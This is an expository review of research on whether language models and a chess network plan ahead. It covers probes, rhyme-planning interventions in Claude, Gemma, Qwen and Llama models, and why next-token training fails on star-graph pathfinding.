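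The probing method also makes it uncertain when the model works out that two quantities are dependent. To test a pair, the researchers cut the text off, added the names of both quantities, and read the answer from the model's last layer at the end of the added text. The trained model had therefore processed the names with all its layers, and may have worked out the dependency only then. A comparison with an untrained model doesn't rule this out, because an untrained model can't work out dependencies at all.

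The solutions are better evidence of look-ahead than the probes. A model that reliably begins with a necessary quantity, and leaves out others it could compute just as easily, must have used information about what the answer requires. The model's mistakes are also consistent with look-ahead. When Ye and colleagues replaced the question with a new one about the same problem, the model sometimes computed unnecessary quantities. In most of these cases, the probe had also wrongly classified the quantity as necessary, so some mistakes were predictable before the model wrote anything. But the researchers didn't test whether changing the model's internal states would change its solution.

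Models still needed depth when they wrote out their steps, because a model must choose each step before writing it. A narrow model with 16 layers solved harder problems than a wide model with four layers, although the wide model was twice as large.

### How far ahead, and how many routes

How much look-ahead a model learns depends on the task. In *Language Model Planning from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) compared models of the same design on continuing sentences from an artificial grammar and on finding paths in a network listed in the prompt.

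They measured the mutual information between a summary of everything the model had computed while reading the prompt and a summary of the state from which it later predicted a particular token. Mutual information is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In the grammar task, it fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens, while in the path task it stayed high.

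When a path had two nodes between start and goal, the model's computation on the prompt held more information about the second node than the first, even though the model writes the first node earlier. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model works backwards from the goal. This fits the circuit in Brinkmann's model, but mutual information alone can't identify an algorithm.

They also tested whether a model keeps track of routes it doesn't take. Each network contained two correct paths and a decoy, with no shared nodes between the correct paths and the decoy. For problems that the model solved, they compared its information about the unused correct path with its information about the decoy:

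| Training | Path length | Information about unused path ÷ decoy | Paths correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 4 nodes | 7.60 | 92% |
| Several tokens at once | 4 nodes | 6.29 | 88% |
| Next token | 6 nodes | 1.45 | 60% |
| Several tokens at once | 6 nodes | 1.82 | 85% |

While processing the prompt, the model thus distinguished the unused path from the decoy, clearly on short paths but only weakly on long ones. It could have done this without comparing two plans, because a search backwards from the goal would pass through both correct paths, and the model could then follow either.

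The rows for several tokens come from models trained to predict several upcoming tokens from each position. This training helped a great deal on long paths but hardly changed how far ahead the models looked in the grammar task. All these measurements are averages over many prompts and depend on a separate network that compresses the models' internal states into a small set of codes. They don't show whether the models use the information in those states.

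### A chess network trained on search results

The best evidence of look-ahead in a strong system with a real use comes from chess. Leela Chess Zero is an engine that combines a neural network with a search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) switched off the search and studied the network, a 15-layer transformer that gives a probability to every legal move. The network receives the current board directly, whereas Othello-GPT had to reconstruct the board from a list of moves.

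Leela's developers trained its network to reproduce the results of searches that used an earlier network, not to predict the next token. For each board position, the target was the share of the search devoted to each move, with larger shares for moves that led to good positions later. The target therefore already contained the results of looking ahead, and the network had to learn to produce them in a single pass. The network also has no causal mask, because each of its 64 positions represents a square of the board.

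Jenner and colleagues selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker one did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates with a rook on h4. If the network finds the knight move by looking ahead, its state at h4 should matter before any piece has moved there.

The researchers made a small change to the board that altered the best move. They then patched the original run by copying in the network's internal state from the changed board, one square at a time. In layer 10, patching the square of the third move lowered the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the remaining squares in each puzzle, excluding the first move's square and the changed square, would have reduced it only to about 37%.

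They also found an attention head that often carries information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. The network has about 1.5 million attention weights for each position. Setting only that head's weight between these two squares to zero would have cut a 50% probability to 18% or less in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could predict the third move's square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

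This shows look-ahead along one line of play, in puzzles chosen because they seem to need it. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extends the result to positions up to seven moves ahead and finds evidence that the network considers several lines. How far ahead the network looks varies greatly with the position.

Even successful look-ahead doesn't always determine the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found thousands of puzzles where a middle layer favoured the winning move but the final output did not. The same tests as before showed that the network still represented the later moves and that these representations raised the probability of the winning move. But the last layers favoured safer moves over sacrifices and attacks. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the network against this preference,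 it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. The training target would have given the winning move almost all the probability, so the mistake came from what the network had learned, not from the target itself.

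## Planning ahead for a word in large language models

Leela's training target already contained the results of a search, but a language model's target is only the next token, and ordinary text doesn't mark the word a line is heading for. Early evidence that language models prepare such words came from probes. Later studies changed the models' internal states to see whether the words changed too.

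### Future words in a model's states

After "Madison Square Garden is located in", a language model should write "New York City". In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested how much of such a continuation is already present in a single internal state. They took the vector at the last word, here "in", from one layer of GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion parameters, and inserted it at the end of an unrelated prompt optimised to bring out the vector's contents. When they also supplied the next token ("New" in this example), the model's prediction of the following token matched its original prediction in over 48% of cases, compared with 20.1% for a table of which token usually follows which.

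The test covered only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, so it left out harder text. The match was 95% where GPT-J's confidence in that token was above 90%, and 26% where it was below 30%.

Pal and colleagues did not present this as planning. Much of it could be a by-product of predicting the next token, as Rofin and colleagues concluded for Gemma 2, because a representation of the city helps predict both "New" and "York". *Where's the Plan?* also reports that, on ordinary text, probes did worse with each additional token ahead, and at eight tokens they did no better than a guess based on word frequencies.

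Broader properties of an answer may be detectable in a model's internal states much earlier. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained small nonlinear probes on the states of eight models at the end of a prompt, before the models began to answer. The probes predicted how long the answer would be and how many steps a maths solution would take. They also predicted, better than chance, which of four animals would appear in a story and which option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning. Probes trained on one set of prompts still worked on another, though less accurately. Dong and colleagues conclude that a model plans part of its response as soon as it has read the prompt.

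But a model needs no plan to write 0, 2, 4, 6, and its output is just as predictable. Dong and colleagues always took the most probable token, so the prompt determined the entire response. A good enough probe could therefore predict any property of the response, even if the model had not yet worked it out. A request for an essay gets a longer answer than a request for a date, so a probe that recognises the kind of request can estimate the length. For the animals and the options, Dong and colleagues compared the probes with random guessing, which doesn't rule out that the probes used similar clues from the prompt.

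Hanna and Ameisen repeated the animal experiment and added an intervention. They gave each model the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduced an animal. In Llama 3 8B, one of the models from the original study, the probe again did well, scoring 0.6 to 0.7 out of 1. They then replaced the state at the prompt's last token in every layer with the state from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested, fewer than 10% of the stories switched to the other animal, and most kept the original one.

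The words before the animal also did little to prepare for it. "A small, curious fox darted into the garage" would work equally well with a cat. The model might still have chosen the fox in advance, because it could get the same information from earlier words of the prompt, which the intervention did not change. But the information the probe found at the last token mostly did not determine the animal.

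### A rabbit at the end of the line

Lindsey and colleagues found better evidence in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have done this without a plan, by choosing sensible words until the line was nearly over and only then selecting one that rhymed and made sense. The researchers initially expected to find a mechanism like this.

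When researchers traced the features that had led to "rabbit", they found an important group active at the line break, before the second line began. Features at the word "it" represented the rhyming sound and activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break. These later promoted the final word of the second line. Since both candidates were active at once, the evidence fits a sum over possible goals better than a single fixed choice.

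To test whether these features controlled the ending, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green", which they had found in another poem. This changed the model's prediction for the last word when they did it at the line break, but not when they did it at other tokens.

The "rabbit" features also influenced the word "like", three words before the end of the line. They activated features that usually precede comparisons, which made "like" more probable. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model's wording changed to suit "habit" instead. Maar and colleagues cite the resulting line as "His hunger was a powerful habit". The same representation therefore affected both the final word and the words leading to it, as the strict definition of latent planning requires.

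Lindsey and colleagues then added the features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended the line with the corresponding word in 70% of cases. Some lines led up to the word well, such as "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit", which followed a first line about moonlight. But in a poem about a bot named Claude, the model wrote "who tried to be helpful and green", where the earlier words hardly prepare for "green". Ending on the right word is therefore evidence of forward planning only. One attempt to produce "rabbit" gave "Soft and slow like a timid hare", so the feature seems to represent the animal as well as the word.

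The 70% measures how often Claude follows a plan that researchers insert, not how often it makes such plans by itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they studied. In the others, Claude may not have planned, or their replacement model may have lacked features for the planned words. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment, because Claude's weights are not public.

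### Steering rhymes in 23 open models

Maar and colleagues wanted a simpler test that would work on any open model. They tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. Their data contained 105 first lines for each of ten rhymes. For each rhyme, they used 85 lines to compute steering vectors and had each model complete the other 20 lines 50 times, adding a vector at a single token to change the rhyme.

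Steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed, except in two small models that rhymed badly even without steering. After "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", Gemma 2 9B normally favoured "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When Maar and colleagues steered it towards words that rhyme with "pain", it favoured a line ending in "sun and rain".

A changed rhyme is weak evidence of planning by itself. The position where steering worked in every model was the last word of the first line, typically in the lower layers, where the state still mostly represents that word. Changing the state there is close to replacing "brick" with "pain" in the prompt. The rhyme would change in the same way if the model computed it only at the end of the second line, by attending to the first. If an earlier state's effect on a later word were enough to show planning,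 the state at "neither" would count as a plan for "nor".

Maar and colleagues therefore also examined the words before the rhyme, using what they call a regeneration test. They took a finished second line, deleted its last word, removed the first line so that nothing indicated a rhyme, and asked the model to fill in the missing word. If "And stood for years, enduring every" leads to a word that rhymes with "brick" more often than lines written for other rhymes do, the earlier words must have made the rhyme more likely. In all 23 models, the intended rhyme came up more often than chance.

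A shared topic could explain part of this. A first line about darkness tends to produce a second line about darkness, where "night" is a likely ending whatever the rhyme. But a shared topic can't easily explain why the test worked about as well on steered lines, where the first line had been written to suit a different rhyme.

Maar and colleagues also steered answers to questions, using pairs such as "an eye" and "a heart". The proportions of "a" and "an" shifted in the expected direction in all 23 models, even though steering often failed to change the noun. They conclude that implicit planning is a universal mechanism, present in models with about one billion parameters or more.

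They had less success steering two of the models towards a particular word, so that a line would end with "night" instead of "light", or the reverse. Steering changed the probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. These models seem to represent mainly the sound the line should end with. The first line determines that sound, whereas "rabbit" was one of several words Claude could have chosen.

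### "An" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen looked for much shorter plans, in which a model has to anticipate a word to choose the one before it. They tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on descriptions such as "Someone who handles financial records is". Every model usually wrote "a" when "a" was correct. The two smallest never wrote "an", and only the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right.

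The smaller models could often work out the noun, since they produced it when given the correct article. The problem is clearer with verbs. Given "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", small models could work out the answer but wrote "there are 1 dog". Models with at least eight billion parameters always correctly chose "is". The models did worse in Spanish, where even the best one chose the feminine article "la" in fewer than 60% of the cases that required it, and the researchers found few features for the planned nouns.

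In successful English examples, features for accounting activated other features that promoted "an". Ablating the accounting features made "an" less likely but had almost no effect on examples that needed "a". This makes sense if "a" is the default and a model needs information about the noun only to choose "an". The models with four and eight billion parameters often failed, but amplifying the features helped them, so they had the beginnings of the mechanism.

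Hanna and Ameisen found that the noun influences the article mainly through other features, rather than the "accountant" feature simply promoting "an" because the two words often occur together. When they amplified the planning features while holding all other features fixed, most of the improvement disappeared. The model might also treat "an accountant" as one long word, which would require no planning, but they consider this much less plausible for "is 1 dog left".

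Models showed something similar in Chinese, where the word between a number and a noun depends on the noun, so that horses take one measure word and cows another. In a test on ten sentences, replacing the features for one planned noun with those for another produced the expected measure word 52% of the time in the most responsive model.

Maar and colleagues found planning in smaller models partly because their test was easier to pass. Their prompts began with one example of "a" and one of "an", and they counted any shift between the two articles, even one too small to change which article the model wrote. Hanna and Ameisen counted how often the correct article was the model's top prediction.

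Maar and colleagues also tried the verb task on Gemma 3 27B. One question asked how many keys remain when four out of seven are lost. Steering towards the answer 1 made the model write "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. When the researchers inserted "is" themselves, the model never continued with "1", so the verb alone did not cause the wrong number. But across all questions with the answer 3, steering changed the verb in only 9.4% of cases. If the question about keys was one of the ten test questions, it accounts for nearly the whole effect.

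### Rhymes fetched near the end of the line

An article comes directly before its noun, but planning a rhyme could affect a whole line. Hanna and Ameisen therefore gave the Qwen3 models the first lines of 985 couplets to complete. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time. For instance, after "Fury burns where calm once stayed", it wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid".

The mechanism they found resembles what Lindsey and colleagues had expected in Claude. The model shows little sign of a plan when it begins the second line. Partway through, features that respond to the approaching end of a line of poetry become active. They direct attention back to the end of the first line, which brings information about the sound of "stayed" into the second line and makes "laid" more probable.

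Interventions supported this account. When Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the approaching end of the line, all but the smallest model rhymed less than 20% of the time, even on couplets they had originally rhymed correctly. When the researchers amplified the same features early in the line, most models produced a rhyme more than two words too soon.

Hanna and Ameisen next replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those from another couplet. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. In the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, the words before the rhyme also changed more than random sampling would explain. To test whether these new words suited the new rhyme, they removed the last word from the original line and from the steered one, then had the steered model finish both. It produced the new rhyme about equally often with either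 line, so they conclude that these models do little backward planning in couplets.

In a few couplets, however, a feature for "night" was already active before the model wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen amplified such features while the models continued ordinary children's stories. The larger models sometimes wrote a suitable phrase leading up to the word, such as "had a recurring dream". But even in the best case, only 10% of the outputs contained the word, remained coherent and adapted the wording before it.

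### Whether the rhyme moves to the line break

In Claude, the planned words appeared at the line break. *Where's the Plan?* looks for similar planning in 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. In the largest model of each family, a probe predicted the rhyme word much more accurately from the line break than from the first token of the second line. In Gemma 3, the difference in accuracy grew from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest. The rhyme came eight tokens later on average, and probes on ordinary text had found nothing useful at that distance.

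The researchers then paired first lines that called for different rhymes, such as one ending in "fright" and one ending in "fear". They copied the state at the line break from one run into the other and counted how often the model switched rhymes. This worked only in Gemma 3 27B, where copying at the best layer produced the other rhyme in 63% of completions. In that model's early layers, changing the state at the last word of the first line switched the rhyme. From about layer 30 of 62, that effect fell sharply, and changing the state at the line break had more effect. In the other models, the rhyme depended on the last word throughout.

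In Gemma 3 27B, five attention heads carry most of the information about the rhyme to the line break. Replacing only the information these heads took from the last word changed the rhyme in 57% of completions, nearly as many as replacing the whole state did.

The 63% figure is imprecise because it comes from only five pairs of prompts, with 20 completions each. Results for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. The researchers calculated a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 78% by repeatedly resampling the pairs, but this interval is also rough because five pairs allow only 126 different combinations.

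The contrast between models is more reliable. For every other model, the upper end of the interval was at most 21%. A steering experiment with far more prompts also found that, among the largest models of the three families, only Gemma 3 27B used the line break. In that model, steering succeeded in 85% to 95% of cases.

Maar and colleagues had likewise found a pronounced effect at the line break in Gemma 3 27B. They also found one in Gemma 2 9B, which *Where's the Plan?* does not cover. Size alone therefore can't explain the difference, because a model with nine billion parameters uses the line break and one with 70 billion does not.

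Even Gemma 3 27B does not depend completely on the line break. When Maar and colleagues blocked attention to the line break, the model still rhymed well by using the last word of the first line. It also rhymed well when they blocked only that word, but it failed when they blocked both positions.

Moving the rhyme to the line break could help the model even though it adds no information, since the last word already determines the sound. The model could use the later layers at the line break to work out which words would fit. Claude's features for "rabbit" and "habit" suggest that it does this. Nobody has shown the same for Gemma, although the partial success in steering Gemma 3 27B towards "night" or "light" is consistent with it.

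### How the results fit together

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from different tests:

| What the researchers tested | Result |
|---|---|
| Whether changing the state at the last word of the first line changes the rhyme | Yes in most models, weakly or not at all in the smallest Qwen3 models |
| Whether the words before the rhyme make it more likely without the first line | Yes in all 23 models of Maar and colleagues |
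| Whether a steered model finds the new rhyme more easily after the steered words than after the original ones | Hardly, in Qwen3 |
| Whether changing the state at the line break changes the rhyme | Clearly in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B |
| Whether a particular planned word shapes the line | Yes in some Claude poems |

The second and third rows seem to conflict, since both concern backward planning and both studies included Qwen3 models. But Maar and colleagues removed the first line, while Hanna and Ameisen kept it and continued to steer. Let $a$ be the first line, $b$ the second line without its last word, and $r$ the event that the last word has the intended rhyme. Then Bayes' rule gives

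$$\frac{P(r\mid a,b)}{1-P(r\mid a,b)}=\frac{P(r\mid b)}{1-P(r\mid b)}\times\frac{P(a\mid r,b)}{P(a\mid \text{not }r,b)}.$$

The first factor on the right is the odds of the rhyme given only the words before it, which the regeneration test measures. The second is how strongly the first line favours the rhyme. Suppose a model's choice of words raises the probability of the rhyme from 2% to 10% when the first line is missing. If including the first line multiplies the odds by 400, the same choice raises the probability from 89% to 98%, an increase of about a tenth instead of fivefold.

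These numbers are invented, and the argument only partly explains the Qwen3 result. The steered models produced the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. The steering may have almost completely determined the rhyme in some couplets and failed in others, where it would also have changed few of the earlier words. An average over both groups would then show little difference. Applying both tests to the same steered lines would show whether this happened.

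The remaining dispute is about what counts as planning. Maar and colleagues count any use of the rhyme in choosing the earlier words as backward planning. Hanna and Ameisen also require those words to suit the rhyme.

The claim that planning is universal is reasonable if "planning" means a weak effect, in which the required sound influences some of the words before the rhyme. The claim would be misleading if it suggested that small models usually choose the last word of a line and then build the line around it. The clearest example of a model doing this comes from a single closed model.

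### What next-token training alone produces

Claude 3.5 Haiku is also a commercial assistant that received further training after pretraining. Its rabbit shows that a language model can plan a word, but it can't show that next-token prediction alone teaches this. For that, we need base models, which have completed only pretraining:

| Study | Base models | Models trained further |
|---|---|---|
| Pal and colleagues | GPT-J-6B | none |
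| Dong and colleagues | four in the main tests | four in the main tests |
| Lindsey and colleagues | none | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Maar and colleagues | 11 | 12 |
| Hanna and Ameisen | choice of article and verb only | all main experiments |
| *Where's the Plan?* | identifies models only by family and size | identifies models only by family and size |

The base models that Maar and colleagues tested provide the best evidence about pretraining. They passed the regeneration test, and steering changed the articles in their answers. The base versions of Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B also responded to steering at the line break, so pretraining can produce even this more elaborate way of handling a rhyme. However, the analysis that found the two attention heads carrying rhyme information to later words in Gemma 2 9B used the instruction-tuned version, which had learned to follow requests.

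Base models generally rhymed less often than their instruction-tuned versions and scored lower on the planning measures. Maar and colleagues suggest that further training may strengthen planning. But it may instead just make a model more likely to treat "A rhyming couplet:" as a request for a rhyme. All their planning measures rise with the ability to rhyme, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

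Further training does not help with every task. The base Qwen3 models with at least 1.7 billion parameters chose "an" correctly somewhat more often than the versions trained further. The base models were much worse at choosing "is" when only one animal remained, although they could work out the number. Hanna and Ameisen attribute the difference to the data, because descriptions of people and things resemble pretraining text, while instruction tuning emphasises mathematics. They compared only the models' choices here, so the features behind "an" may differ between the two versions.

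Dong and colleagues found that probes predicted the length of an answer and the number of reasoning steps less well in base models. The probes still did better than chance at predicting the animal in a story and the option chosen after an explanation. Like the other probe results, these do not show that the models used the information.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan separately for each kind of task, and only after they have exhausted simpler ways to reduce the loss. Articles are very common, and a model that anticipates the noun is immediately better at predicting "an". Rhyming couplets are rarer, and a model can predict most of their words without knowing the ending. A model that waits until near the end of the line to look back for the rhyme may still get most of the possible reduction in loss. They also suspect that teacher forcing weakens the pressure to plan, because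 a model that fails to predict "an" still receives the correct article before it predicts the noun.

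## When next-token training fails to teach planning

Some critics think the help a model receives from teacher forcing prevents it from learning to plan. A better-known criticism is that during generation the model has to continue from its own uncorrected mistakes.

### Errors that compound in generation

Bachmann and Nagarajan attribute the argument about generation to a 2024 lecture by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, among others, and trace earlier versions to work on imitation learning from 2006 and 2010. If a model makes an error at each token with probability $e$, the probability that an answer of $n$ tokens contains no error is

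$$(1-e)^n.$$

If each token independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 100-token answer has a 37% chance of containing no errors, and a 1,000-token answer has a 0.004% chance. Reducing the error rate to 0.1% raises the chance for 1,000 tokens to 37%, but a 10,000-token answer would almost certainly contain an error.

The formula assumes the error rate is the same for every token of every answer. Suppose instead that one problem in ten is too hard for the model, and that it gets 10% of tokens wrong on those problems and none on the others. The average error rate is still 1%, but 90% of its 100-token answers contain no error.

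The argument also assumes that every error is final. A model that writes a wrong sum may correct it on the next line. If it corrects nine errors out of ten, the rate of lasting errors falls from 1% to 0.1%, and 90% of its 100-token answers are right. Most ordinary text also allows many different words at each point, so departing from one particular answer is not necessarily an error.

These numbers are invented. Dependence between errors can also lower accuracy, as when a model guesses that Maxwell wrote a paper and bases later statements on that guess. The formula therefore sets no general limit on language models. How quickly accuracy falls with length depends on the task and the model, so researchers have to measure it.

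Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that even when errors compound, a program that checks the model's answers and backtracks might still recover a good plan. It couldn't do so if the model had never learned during training to take the right first step.

### A star with five arms

Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a task in which training fails in this way. Several arms of equal length lead away from a central node, like the points of a star. Here is an example with five arms:

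```
50 → 12 → 83 →  7 → 31
50 → 64 → 29 → 95 → 18
50 →  3 → 71 → 46 → 22
50 → 88 → 15 → 60 →  9
50 → 27 → 54 →  2 → 76
```

The prompt lists the 20 edges in random order, followed by the start, 50, and the node at the end of one arm, say 22. The model has to write the path 50, 3, 71, 46, 22. The numbers change from example to example, so the model can't memorize a map. A person could solve the puzzle by working backwards from 22 to 46, 71 and 3.

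Teacher forcing turns the puzzle into four separate predictions:

| Path so far | Next node | Easiest way to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | Trace the arm back from 22 |
| 50, 3 | 71 | Find the edge that starts at 3 |
| 50, 3, 71 | 46 | Find the edge that starts at 71 |
| 50, 3, 71, 46 | 22 | Find the edge that starts at 46 |

Only the choice of 3 requires look-ahead. For the other nodes, the model can look up one edge in the prompt and copy its second number. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a show horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. Hans stopped tapping when he noticed involuntary cues from his trainer and gave wrong answers when the trainer was absent. The true previous node is a similar cue, and it is absent when the model generates a path by itself.

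A model that has learned only the shortcut picks one of the five arms uniformly at random and then follows it without a mistake. It might write 50, 88, 15, 60, 9, which is a valid path to the wrong endpoint. Its loss is $\ln 5$, or 1.61 nats, at the first choice and zero afterwards. A model that traced the arm back from the goal would have zero loss throughout. Planning therefore lowers the next-token loss, but gradient descent fails to find the plan.

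### How the shortcut removes the training signal

Early in training, the model's errors at 46, 71 and 3 could each help it learn one step of the backward search. But the gradient on the right token's logit is the model's probability for that token minus 1, so it shrinks to zero as the prediction becomes certain. Once the model has learned the shortcut, it learns nothing more from predicting 71, 46 and 22, and only the choice of 3 still produces an error.

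Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that this one error isn't enough, because a partly correct search gives no better answers than guessing. If the network could use any of ten operations for each of the three backward steps, there would be 1,000 combinations, and only one would find the right arm. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the length of the arm. They acknowledge that a network inclined to repeat the same operation at every step would have only ten possibilities to try.

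Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024) support the argument in *The Belief State Transformer*. They prove that once a model has perfected the shortcut, learning to choose the right arm is at least as hard as learning parity, where a partly correct method is also no better than guessing.

Bachmann and Nagarajan tested a small transformer trained from scratch, the pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, a network with a different architecture. They trained each on 200,000 examples until it fitted all of them, which means that it had memorised the right first choice for each. On new stars with five arms of this length, they found:

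| Test | Small transformer | GPT-2 Large | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete path correct after normal training | 19.1% | 19.4% | 20.2% |
| Follows a randomly chosen arm to its end | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Complete path correct when trained to write it backwards | 100% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Complete path correct when trained without the true earlier nodes | 0% | 99.0% | 0% |

The first row is the result expected from guessing. For the second row, the researchers inserted the first node of a random arm and let the model continue. The model followed that arm regardless of the goal, as expected if it had learned the shortcut. The task became easy when the model wrote the path backwards, because each node has only one predecessor.

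The model fails because the shortcut removes the rest of the path as a source of training signal. Compounding errors don't explain the failure, since the small transformer nearly always completed the path when the researchers supplied the right first node, even on much longer arms. The shortcut doesn't directly interfere with learning the first choice either, since GPT-2 Large was right only 18.9% of the time even when it was trained to predict that node alone.

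### Changes that make the star learnable

Brinkmann and colleagues' transformer was also trained by next-token prediction with teacher forcing, yet it learned to trace paths back from a goal in trees. Some more specific feature of the star graph must therefore contribute to the failure.

Frydenlund (*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, 2024) identified overfitting as part of the problem. With five arms and 100 possible node numbers, there are about $5\times10^{41}$ different puzzles, so the training examples almost never include the same star with two different goals. A model can therefore fit the first choice using accidental patterns in the numbers. Frydenlund added copies of each star with other goals to show more clearly that the answer depends on the goal.

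With this change, ordinary teacher forcing sometimes taught the task to an encoder–decoder, a transformer in which one part reads the whole prompt without a causal mask. With three arms, the encoder–decoder succeeded in 3 of 11 runs when each star had one extra copy and in 5 of 11 when each had two, but it never succeeded with five arms. The usual kind of language model, which has a causal mask throughout, never learned the task when the edges were in random order.

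Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, then found ways to teach small stars to this kind of model too. He placed the goal before the list of edges and generated new examples throughout training. That alone was not enough, and the models still guessed on a star with only nine nodes. But several changes to the training examples worked:

| Change | Can the model still copy the later nodes? | Result |
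|---|---|---|
| The goal can be any node on the arm | Yes | Learns small stars |
| Arms differ in length from one star to another | Yes | Learns small stars |
| Random tokens or blanks replace some of the true earlier nodes | Sometimes | Learns small stars |
| Certain branching trees replace the stars in training | Sometimes | Learns small stars |
| The model first writes the first and last node of every arm | Yes | Succeeds in 4 of 80 runs |

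The first two changes leave the shortcut fully available, so it can't be the whole cause of the failure. Frydenlund argues that these changes work because they divide the search into smaller problems. If the goal is 3, the model only has to copy it. If the goal is 71, the model has to look up one edge to find 3, and if the goal is 46, it has to look up two. Each additional edge adds one step to a method that already works. In the original task, the goal is always at the end of an arm, so the model has to discover all the steps at once. Brinkmann's random trees contained goals at different depths, which may be why training succeeded there.

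The last row suggests that planning is not the main difficulty. To match an arm's first node with its last, a model only has to follow one arm through the shuffled edges without writing the nodes in between. The models rarely learned to do this, even though it doesn't require choosing between arms.

Frydenlund's methods also became less reliable as he added arms or made them longer, and he tested no more than five arms. The details of training mattered a great deal. Hu and colleagues had also tried varying the goal, and their model only guessed. When Frydenlund repeated this with settings close to theirs, 3 of 20 runs succeeded, so someone who tried only one or two could easily have concluded that the method didn't work.

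A larger pretrained model can learn the original five-arm task. Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) report in *Looking beyond the next token* that ordinary next-token training gave Llama 3.2 3B perfect accuracy on it, while the 1B version got 20%. With 20 arms, both models did no better than chance. The researchers speculate that pre-caching improves with model size. The larger model might also have learned something useful in pretraining, a possibility that Bachmann and Nagarajan had allowed for.

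*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) nevertheless calls the star a textbook counterexample to next-token learning. This is fair for small networks trained on the unmodified examples, but next-token prediction can sometimes teach the search if only the examples or the size of the model is changed.

### Predicting several tokens at once

The most direct remedy is to withhold the true path from the input. In the last row of Bachmann and Nagarajan's results above, identical dummy tokens replaced the path, so the model had to work out every node from the prompt. GPT-2 Large also learned ten-arm stars this way, with 97.8% accuracy. On the five-arm star, it learned to predict the later nodes first, as we would expect if it was learning to work backwards from the goal.

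However, it got nothing right on stars with 20 arms, or on stars with two arms of 20 nodes each. The small transformer learned only the simplest star, and Mamba learned none. Without the shortcut, most of these networks couldn't fit the training examples.

A less drastic remedy is multi-token prediction. The model still receives the true earlier tokens, but extra output layers also predict tokens further ahead. For example, after 50 it has to predict both 3 and 71. It can't find 71 by looking up the edge from 3, because it hasn't received 3 yet. The developers of DeepSeek-V3, a large language model from 2024, used a version of this method, so next-token prediction is not the only pretraining objective in current use.

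In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on star graphs with two arms of five nodes. Next-token training never exceeded 50% accuracy, however much data they used. Training the model to predict one additional token gave 100% accuracy after 500,000 examples. Both models generated one token at a time, so the improvement came entirely from the change in training.

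They also prove, for a simplified two-layer transformer, that this objective can teach a model to trace a path backwards. The proof covers stars with two arms of three nodes. Take the edges 3→7, 6→0, 7→2 and 3→6, followed by the goal, 0, and the start, 3. The model has to choose 6, and the solution it learns works like this:

1. The first layer copies the token from one position back. At the end of the prompt, where the token is 3, this retrieves the goal, 0. At the 0 in the edge 6→0, it retrieves 6.
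2. The second layer, at the end of the prompt, searches the edge list for 0 and copies what the first layer stored there, which is 6.

The token after the 6 will be the goal, which is always one position back from the end of the prompt. In the simplified model, the output layer that predicts this token reads the first layer directly, so errors in that prediction train the first layer to look one position back, whatever the second layer is doing. The second layer then only has to learn to match numbers.

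In next-token training, gradient descent moves the first layer's attention away from the position it needs to copy, the one just before the end. That position contains the goal, which is never the right next node. The right node appears somewhere in the edge list, and because the second layer at first attends equally to all positions, the model can improve its guess by copying more from that list.

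The proof depends on strong simplifications. Huang and colleagues fix parts of the network, restrict its weights and train the two layers one after the other. On longer arms, the token after next is usually not the goal, so the first layer can't learn from it as easily. But they found similar attention patterns in an eight-layer transformer trained on stars with five arms of five nodes, which suggests the mechanism isn't limited to the simplified case.

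Multi-token prediction doesn't always work on that star. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports that models with four output layers failed to learn it, while a model trained to rank tokens by how soon they would appear got every path right. Frydenlund also had good results with a ranking objective. It may be easier to learn that 71 is on the coming path than to learn its exact position.

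Training a model to predict further ahead can also make it worse at predicting the next token. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* tested three multi-token objectives, including the one proposed by Hu and colleagues, and found significantly worse next-token predictions with all three.

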